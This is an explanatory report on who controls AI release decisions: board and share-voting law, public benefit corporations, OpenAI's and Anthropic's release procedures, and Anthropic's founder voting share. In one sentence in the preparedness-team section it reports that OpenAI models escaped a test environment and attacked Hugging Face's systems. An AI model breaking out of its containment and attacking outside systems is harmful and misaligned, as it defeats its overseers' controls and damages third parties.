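# Who controls release decisions at AI companies: voting shares, boards, funding and claims of independence

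## Shares, votes, boards and the decision to release a model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large AI models and decide whether to launch, restrict, delay, withhold or withdraw them. Each of these choices is a release decision. Managers make most release decisions, but they answer to a board of directors, whose members are elected by whoever holds the necessary votes. Investors, suppliers, employees and governments can put pressure on all of these people even without votes.

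Company law determines who holds each of these powers, and for most large American companies that is Delaware law. Anthropic is also incorporated in Delaware, as it notes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

### The chain of control

The central rule, section 141(a) in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, is that a board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Every other American state has an equivalent rule. Shareholders therefore have no right to run daily operations, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of law-school textbooks. Someone who owns a third of an AI company cannot, as a shareholder, order its engineers to hold a model back.

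Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, shareholders normally elect directors at an annual meeting, and the candidates with the most votes win even if they fall short of a majority. A company can change many of these default rules in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document, also called the charter) or in its more detailed bylaws. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Shareholders also vote on fundamental changes such as mergers and charter amendments, as Open Casebook's *Shareholder Voting* explains.

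*The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to its company law, counts hiring and firing executive officers among a board's ordinary business decisions. The chief executive and other officers run the company under the board's direction. Directors may rely in good faith on what officers and employees tell them, although their duty of care obliges them to assess it critically. A board that reviews a model launch will therefore often depend on test results and risk summaries from the same managers who propose the launch.

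A board can also delegate its powers to a committee, which in Delaware may consist of one director, so one person could lawfully hold the power to stop a model's release. The committee can exercise nearly all of the board's authority, but it cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that by law require a shareholder vote.

These rules can vary between companies. Section 141(a) itself allows a charter to give the board's powers to someone else. Section 122(18) of the Delaware Code also lets a company make contracts with present or future shareholders despite the rule that the board manages the company. Such a contract is one way to give an investor a veto, which is a right to block specified company actions without holding a majority of votes.

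### Owning value and holding votes

A share normally carries a claim on the company's value and, by default, one vote. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company's charter separate the two by creating classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers.

Suppose a company has 100 shares, each with an equal claim on profits. The founder owns 10 and outside investors own 90. The company then raises money by selling investors 30 new ordinary shares. The founder's share of the votes before and after the sale depends on the voting rights set out in the charter.

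| Arrangement | Founder's share of value | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per share | 10% | 10% |
| Founder's shares carry ten votes each | 10% | 52.6% (100 of 190) |
| The same, after the sale of 30 new shares | 7.7% | 45.5% (100 of 220) |
| Ordinary shares, plus one special share fixed at 50.1% of all votes, after the same sale | 7.7% | 53.9% |

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can own a tenth of the company and still have the majority of votes needed to fill every board seat, but loses that majority once the company sells enough new stock. New stock does not dilute a special voting share that carries a fixed percentage of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders have such a share, with 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights, while partners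 including Amazon and Google hold stock with economic value but almost no votes. Separating votes from economic value has become common. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years.

A shareholder with a majority of the votes does not always get to elect a majority of the board. A charter can provide for cumulative voting, which lets shareholders concentrate all their votes on a few candidates. In the table's second row, with five seats to fill, the founder would have 500 votes to distribute and the investors 450. The investors could guarantee themselves two seats by putting 225 votes on each of two candidates.

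More important for AI companies, a charter can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. It can also give some directors more votes than others. At Anthropic, a separate trust with no financial stake elects most of the board. Determining who controls a company therefore requires knowing both who holds the general vote and who picks the directors who can outvote the rest.

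### What a company can decide about a model

In a general launch, the company opens a model to anyone who signs up or pays, through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests. In a restricted release, the company gives access only to chosen users, or gives everyone a version with some abilities switched off. Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model. As of June 2026, it had not released the model widely but was using it with partners to find and close security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

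A company can also delay a launch, perhaps for more testing, or withhold a model from customers with no planned release date. Its own staff may keep using a withheld model. Withdrawing a model ends access that users already have.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

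When a company keeps the weights and runs the model itself, every request passes through computers it controls, so it can add a filter, cut off a customer or shut the model down for everyone. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies and can retrain them to remove safeguards. The company can take down its download page or sue people who break the licence, but it has no technical means of reaching the copies. Publishing the weights is the one release decision that nobody can reverse, so any power over it has to be used before publication.

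### Direct and indirect override

A direct override is the power to reverse or block a particular release decision, while an indirect override is the power to replace the people who decide or to change the rules they follow.

At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee of the nonprofit parent has direct power over releases. It can halt the release of a model even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Anthropic's trust has indirect power. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*) that the trust cannot determine what directors or managers do from day to day. If the trustees disagree, they have to remove directors, and Gadinis doubted that they could always remove a majority.

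An invented case shows how far this indirect power reaches. Larkfield AI has five directors. A charity holds a special share that gives it only the right to elect and remove three of them. In March the chief executive proposes launching a new model. The charity's staff read the test results and object, but their objection has no legal force. The board approves the launch by four votes to one, and the model goes on sale. The charity then replaces its three directors. In April the new board dismisses the chief executive by three votes to two, and her successor withdraws the model.

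The charity could not block the launch, but within weeks it had replaced the people who approved it. The public still had access to the model for a month. If Larkfield had published the weights in March, the new board could not have reversed the release and could only have changed later decisions.

The charity was also lucky that its charter made directors easier to replace. Many charters bar shareholders from acting by written consent, so they have to act at a meeting. Only the board, or someone authorised by the charter or bylaws, can call one before the annual meeting. Some companies also stagger their elections so that about a third of the seats come up each year. Unless the charter provides otherwise, shareholders in those companies can remove a director early only for cause, so even an outsider supported by every shareholder may need two annual meetings to replace a majority of the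 board.

However, an indirect override can work even if no one uses it. A chief executive who expects the charity to dismiss her may drop the launch in February, and outsiders would probably never learn why.

The other form of indirect override is changing the rules, which the law limits. The Delaware Code gives a class of shares its own vote on any charter amendment that would harm that class's special rights. So the founder in the table could not use a general majority alone to strip another holder's special share of its powers.

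Because managers act under the board's direction, a board can overrule them on any launch unless the charter says otherwise. This does not necessarily mean that managers must ask the board first. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas law school told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's case to defer to the board on such questions. Directors who first hear of a launch when it happens can still order the model withdrawn, though that may achieve little by then.

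### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), and so is OpenAI's commercial company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines a PBC as a for-profit company that intends to produce a public benefit. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains in the long run, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed before selling shares to the public.

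The statute does not rank or weight these interests. One board could launch a risky model because the revenue will pay for safety research, another could shelve the same model, and both could claim to have balanced the interests. Courts will seldom decide between them, because a director meets the duty if the decision is informed, free of personal interest and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

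Delaware courts also defer to directors of ordinary companies. Under the business judgment rule, they uphold a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly. An ordinary board could probably defend a six-month delay by arguing that a disaster would ruin the company. The PBC form makes the most difference when the choice that benefits the public clearly costs shareholders money. In Ortutay's report, Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the company's advisers thought it was worth that, according to Gadinis, even directors who distrusted him would have breached their duties by refusing. Directors of a PBC could have considered factors other than the price.

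Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and Section 367 requires them to own, individually or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less. In a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation in mid-2026, 2% is $20 billion of stock, while $2 million is 0.0002%. Once Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, even a small pension fund could own enough of them to sue.

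Winning such a lawsuit is harder. Unless the charter says otherwise, directors without a conflict of interest who fail to strike the balance do not, by that failure alone, act in bad faith or breach their duty of loyalty. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, so a shareholder who wins under such a charter might get a court order but no money from the directors.

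The public has no such claim. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone harmed by a model may be able to sue under other law, perhaps for negligence, but cannot ask a court to enforce the company's promise to benefit humanity. A PBC must report on its progress to shareholders at least every two years, using objectives and standards chosen by its board, but it has to publish the report only if its charter or bylaws require that.

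In its account of the trust, Anthropic wrote that Delaware law "expressly permits" directors to balance shareholders' interests with other aims, but in the registration statement it told investors that the company is "required" to do so. The statute does require it, but because the test is so lenient and so few people can sue, the law seems to work more like permission in practice. It protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit and does little to compel one that does not. There is little experience to go on, since the PBCs already on the stock market, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI.

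### Controlled companies

Stock exchange rules can also depend on voting power. On Nasdaq, a company may count as a "controlled company" if one person, group or other entity holds more than 50% of the voting power. Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook* explains that a controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors on its board, or the usual compensation committee of independent directors. "Independent" here means, roughly, free of ties to the company and its management that could cloud a director's judgment. A director can meet this definition without being independent of the shareholder who elected them.

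The test is based on votes regardless of the shares' value, so the founder with a tenth of the shares and 52.6% of the votes could qualify. It also does not determine who picks most of the board. Anthropic tells investors that it is a controlled company and, on the same page, that its trust generally elects and removes the majority of its directors.

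## How a lab decides whether to release a model

A release decision usually starts several levels below the board, with the staff who test the model and write up the results. The largest AI developers have each published a policy for the most dangerous cases that states which test results require extra protection and who may approve a launch. Although the companies wrote these policies themselves and mostly adopted them voluntarily, the policies are still the best public evidence of who decides.

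OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describe in detail the steps for deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company was still applying it in September 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company staff, with outside testers in some cases | Company experts, usually with outside comments |
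| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | The experts, in a draft Risk Report |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board does | A committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it | Hears of the decision afterwards, and must approve the report in one special case |
| Who approves changes to the policy | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, after consulting the trust |

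### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers only harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could cause such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and it then needs safeguards before launch. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even during development. Other company policies cover other concerns, such as political persuasion.

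OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and on an existing model if it changes the terms of access enough, for instance by publishing the weights. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of leaders from across the company. SAG either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a closer study, which can involve outside evaluators or experiments in a biology laboratory.

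For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, which safeguards protect against it, how well they work and how much risk remains. SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. It can do so without SAG's participation. OpenAI states this explicitly so that SAG cannot "filibuster", or hold up a launch by never finishing its review. Leadership also appoints SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who has the final say within the group. The chief executive could therefore replace a member who raises objections when that member's term ends.

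The board's Safety and Security Committee may review decisions and demand reports, and a separate agreement with California's attorney general also lets it halt a release. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. However, the framework does not require the chief executive to consult the committee or the board before a launch, so they have to notice a problem in time to intervene.

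OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities and weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce what it is doing. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. The framework names no separate approver for this exception, so presumably the chief executive grants it too.

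*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, praises the 2025 version for clearer thinking than the old one about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards generally omit how much assurance OpenAI needs, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This seems a fair criticism of the central test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI sets no figure for "sufficiently" and leaves that decision to the person who wants to launch the product.

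### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's procedure centers on a Risk Report, which its experts draft every three to six months. The report covers each model available to the public and some that only staff use. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, which then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and which development or deployment plans may go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

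The RSO's other powers include approving deployment decisions, settling what the policy means in doubtful cases, and receiving reports that someone has broken it. A report about the RSO must go to at least one director. Anthropic also shares the full Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so a fair number of informed people would see a misleading assessment.

Managers have some room to depart from the safeguards they have published. Anthropic commits either to keep the safeguards described in a Risk Report or to disclose noteworthy departures, generally in the next report. Managers could, for example, relax a safeguard in March and report the change in June, although the policy calls for a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from adding significant risk.

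Kevin Frazier, discussing Anthropic's prospectus, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy supports his remark for ordinary releases, because the board learns of the decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it.

The exception is when an argument from "marginal risk" plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. A company makes this argument when it accepts that models like its own are dangerous but claims that its own adds little risk, because rivals' models pose the danger anyway. In those cases, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. This written mandate gives the trust a direct override in addition to its power over board seats.

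It is hard to tell how often the exception would apply. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, describes the rule in version 3.0 as covering decisions "partly based" on marginal risk. The wording of version 3.4 is narrower because the argument about marginal risk must play a major part in the decision. Anthropic does not define "major", and the RSO, whose own decision the board would be reviewing, makes the judgement calls about the policy.

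Timing is another weakness, because the board's approval applies to Risk Reports and Anthropic does not issue one with every model. When it launches a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not expressly require the board to vote on that analysis. Customers could therefore be using the model before the directors have approved anything about it.

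Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewers may publish their criticisms, but Anthropic does not have to delay a launch until they finish.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have similar policies. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a danger threshold only after an internal governance body finds the safety case adequate. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 rules out releasing a model that reaches its high-risk threshold, and calls for a halt to development of one that reaches its critical threshold, unless the company can reduce the risk. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make particular employees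 the "owners" of particular risks.

None of the three 2025 texts gave anyone outside the company a veto over a launch, though the companies may have changed them since.

### The Astra and Mythos decisions

The clearest test of OpenAI's procedure came in August and September 2026, with a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level.

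The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The 2025 text contains no such standard, and its detailed examples go only as far as High. OpenAI had to work out the standard while the model was already in its research clusters.

OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many other Astra projects stayed paused, but some training and testing continued under stricter controls. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Whether the pause was the halt the framework prescribes depends on whether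 the new controls amounted to a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged.

The new rules moved some power to stop work down to staff. When automated monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive an alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An employee on call can therefore interrupt a training run, but a launch still needs approval from the chief executive or a delegate.

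Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the slowdown on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. A few days earlier, Anthropic had concluded that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Each company reached its conclusion by assessing its own models.

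OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that businesses got access first, to give them time to fix their own security holes. The framework's highest danger rating therefore raised the level of protection needed for release, and management judged that OpenAI had reached it.

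Later that month, however, OpenAI chose not to release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. CBS News attributes the decision to the company. The framework's rules suggest that Altman or his delegate would have made it, with SAG advising. That inference doesn't establish whether SAG recommended the decision, whether Altman made it himself, or whether the Safety and Security Committee pressed for it. The outcome is consistent with all of these possibilities, which have very different implications for who holds power at OpenAI.

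Anthropic's main example is Claude Mythos, which it restricted to selected partners in April 2026. It began with about a dozen, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and then added about 40 organisations. By June the programme had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. This account of the expansion comes from *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, which is weaker evidence than a company document.

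Here too, press accounts credit the company rather than a named person. The Responsible Scaling Policy points to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the RSO. The trust and the board would have had to approve only if marginal risk had been a major part of the argument. That seems unlikely, because it is hard to argue that a model adds little danger while withholding it from the public as unusually dangerous.

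### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

Those who decide whether to release a model rely on the people who test it. In August 2026, OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagreed about what had happened to OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and, according to the report, described the change as streamlining.

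OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The Next Web had first published that article without asking OpenAI for comment. The spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

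Both accounts describe senior staff in charge of separate subjects, but they differ over whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Constantin worried that no single team any longer "holds the whole picture". A model that is moderately good at both biology and hacking might look acceptable to each specialist but alarming to someone who considered the two together. Jain could consider them together, and so could SAG, which receives the reports for every category.

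OpenAI had seemed to want one person in this role. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the company was advertising for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. But the framework does not require a separate preparedness team. Even if the *Financial Times* was entirely right, OpenAI broke none of its own rules, and the chief executive could make the change without the board's consent.

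### Who can rewrite the rules

OpenAI's managers can change the Preparedness Framework that limits their decisions, which weakens it as a limit. As with a launch, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation on the change, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The board can reverse the change, as it can any other decision under the framework, but it does not have to approve it first.

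OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. By 18 August 2026, with its Astra model possibly at that level, the company was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, more than three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. Management was revising the rules while applying them to the company's most dangerous model. That may have been unavoidable, since nobody at OpenAI had handled such a model before, but it meant that the written rules constrained the release decision less than they appeared to.

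OpenAI (2026) published a second document with a firmer legal basis, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May to meet its duties under California and EU law. Several officers, including the general counsel and the head of information security, can propose changes to it, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI must present material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for approval, and must publish them with reasons within 30 days. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a launch.

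Anthropic's written rules give its managers less freedom. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trust can't veto the changes, but it elects most of the directors, so they have a reason to heed its advice. Anthropic must publish the new policy, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect.

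Although the board must approve changes, Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. Some changes were minor, and some gave outsiders more power, such as the trust's right to request a review. Others relaxed the rules. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy allowed six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed and poorer testing.

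The largest change came in version 3.0, from February 2026, which separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The previous policy had committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide standards unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Anthropic still promises that if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained.

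The argument may be correct, but any company that finds its safety rule burdensome could make it. The old promise lasted only until the board voted to replace it. The published log at least lets outsiders see when that happened.

Whoever defines a capability threshold also controls when the stricter procedure begins. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research. It said the threshold had been difficult to put into practice, which is believable. Under the clarification, a model does not meet the threshold if AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays constant because other factors slow it down. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which can require an outside review.

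### Whether a government can block a release

In the United States, no general law appears to require developers to get government permission before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek fines from those that do not. Each company still writes its own framework and decides whether to release the model. In August 2026, members of Congress were trying to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's official website.

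A government can also refuse to use a model. Semafor noted that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Under such a ban, the developer loses a customer but can still supply others.

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though the Act does not require advance approval for such models. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that refuses. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power covers only the EU market, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that a developer has already published.

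## Founder control through special voting shares

A chief executive who approves a model launch can normally lose the job if shareholders elect a new board. Founders can prevent this by keeping a majority of the votes even after selling most of the company. At Meta, founder shares carry several votes each. Anthropic instead created a single share that always carries the same percentage of the vote.

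### Shares with several votes each

Suppose that each founder share carries k votes, that every other voting share carries one, and that the founder owns a fraction f of all the voting shares. The founder then casts kf votes for every 1 − f votes that everyone else casts, so the founder's part of the total vote is:

kf / (kf + 1 − f)

If a founder holds a fraction f of the shares, each with k votes, and every other share has one vote, the founder has a majority when kf > 1 − f, or f > 1/(k + 1). With ten votes a share, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. With 50 votes a share, 2% is enough.

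Meta's special shares carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, holds about 60% of the votes, according to Webull, an investment platform. That implies he owns about 13% of the shares, though this is an approximation because it assumes that nobody else owns ten-vote shares. On the same assumption, Meta could issue about 43 new ordinary shares for every 100 existing shares before Zuckerberg lost his majority, if he sold none of his own. While he has a majority, he can fill every seat on Meta's board and block any ordinary shareholder resolution.

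SpaceX, which has owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026, also has two classes of stock. Webull describes the voting power of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, as significant but gives no figure. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters article republished by Ya Libnan, describes SpaceX's stock market listing as having concentrated power with Musk. Whoever controls SpaceX's board can replace xAI's managers.

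### Why Anthropic's founders needed a different design

Multiple votes per share work well for a founder who still owns a tenth of the company, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly owned about 2% before the company went public. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* attributes that figure to a person close to the company and calls it one of the smallest stakes of any founder-chief executive at a listing in recent decades. Amodei would need more than 49 votes a share to have a majority on his own with 2% of the voting shares.

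In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a plan that would give Amodei and six co-founders collective control of slightly more than half of shareholder votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Palantir, a data-analysis company, listed in 2020 with a similar structure, in which a special class of stock tops up its three founders' votes to just under half of the total.

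Anthropic issued its Class F share to the Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders formed to hold it. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no economic rights. The ordinary Class A shares carry the remaining 49.9%. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) quotes the company's warning to buyers of Class A stock that they can't change the outcome of a shareholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote".

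### How few people can direct the Class F share

The Founder LLC's seven members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan. A majority decides how the share votes so, as Wise points out, four people can direct it. The Amodeis need to persuade only two of the others.

If no majority of the members agrees, the Class F share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). For example, if 60% of the Class A votes supported a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40 and the proposal would pass. Seven members will always produce a majority on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could split three to three, which would leave the decision to the public shareholders.

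According to the Reuters article, a co-founder can lose membership in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for "cause". The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

| Members remaining | Members needed to direct the share |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2, for up to 90 days |
| 1 | 1, for up to 90 days |

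The last two rows assume that the majority rule still applies during the 90 days. Even without those rows, two people could control a majority of Anthropic's general vote for years. If the Amodeis were two of the last three members, they would not need anyone else's agreement.

The amount of stock these people must own is also small. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder holds about 240 million Class A shares and could give away 98% of them without losing a say over the Class F share. The remaining 4.8 million shares would be worth roughly $430 million at the price on 20 November 2026, but they would make up only about 0.03% of Anthropic. The last two people directing the Class F share might therefore together own less than 0.1% of the company.

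It is less clear how long the share will last. Lichtenberg describes the minimum as three of the seven founders. The Reuters article counts "co-founders or their successors", and Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the seven can name successors in a confidential, ranked list. It seems more likely that successors count towards the minimum, because the Reuters and Dina accounts agree. If they do, the Class F share could outlast every founder, and the public would not know in advance who would succeed them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely" through the share.

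When the share ends, Anthropic will switch to a staggered board whose directors serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters article. Companies once commonly used such boards to slow hostile takeovers. Public shareholders would then gain a real vote, but they might have to wait up to three years to fill all the seats their votes control.

### The missing co-founder

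Ben Mann has been at Anthropic since it began in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental arm, Anthropic Labs. In a footnote to its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder but states that he will have no say in how the Class F share is voted. According to Dina, a spokesperson told the *San Francisco Standard* that "it's still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" and that his role had not changed.

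Anthropic has been inconsistent about whether Mann is a co-founder. It called him one in an announcement on 14 October, twelve days before it filed the prospectus, but Dario Amodei had spoken of seven co-founders at an event in 2024. The company has not publicly explained why the LLC leaves Mann out. Without him, the group has seven members. With eight, a majority would be five instead of four, and a four-four split would be possible.

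### Adding the founders' ordinary shares

The seven founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their combined power is greater than 50.1%. Published figures allow a rough estimate. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of around 17 billion shares. The shares held by the fund, Amazon and Google are Class N, which have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to the final prospectus, Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%.

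Subtracting those three holdings leaves about 11 billion shares that could be Class A. The founders' seven stakes total almost 1.7 billion shares, or about 15% of these. That gives them about 7.5% of the general vote through Class A shares, and between 57% and 58% in total if all seven vote the same way. Their true share of the vote is probably a little higher, because Microsoft, Nvidia and other partners also hold non-voting stock. It would fall if any of these partners sold their stakes, because Anthropic generally converts Class N shares into voting Class A shares when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

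These additional votes make no difference when the LLC has a majority view, because the Class F share is enough to win most votes. They matter more if the founders disagree and the share follows the Class A result, and would also matter after the share ends.

The same estimate shows what the founders gained by choosing a fixed percentage. Each has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic stock to charitable causes. If their shares carried ten votes each and those they gave away carried one, the pledge would cost them control:

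| | Ten votes per founder share | Class F share plus ordinary shares |
|---|---|---|
| Founders own 15% of voting shares | 64% of the vote | 58% |
| Founders own 3%, after giving away 80% | 24% | 52% |

The Class F share lets the founders keep both their promise to charity and control of the company, whereas with ten-vote shares they would have had to choose. A founder may even keep the votes attached to donated stock. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities.

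### What the founders' votes can decide

The general vote elects only three of Anthropic's seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four with its Class T share, so the founders' 50.1% does not give them a majority of the board.

The founders can, however, now fill a board seat that investors used to control. Under the charter that applied in early October 2026, ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with voting preferred stock elected a third director, Yasmin Razavi, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Since the listing, the general vote has controlled all three seats. Daniela Amodei chairs the board and also sits on its nominating committee, which the exemption for controlled companies allows.

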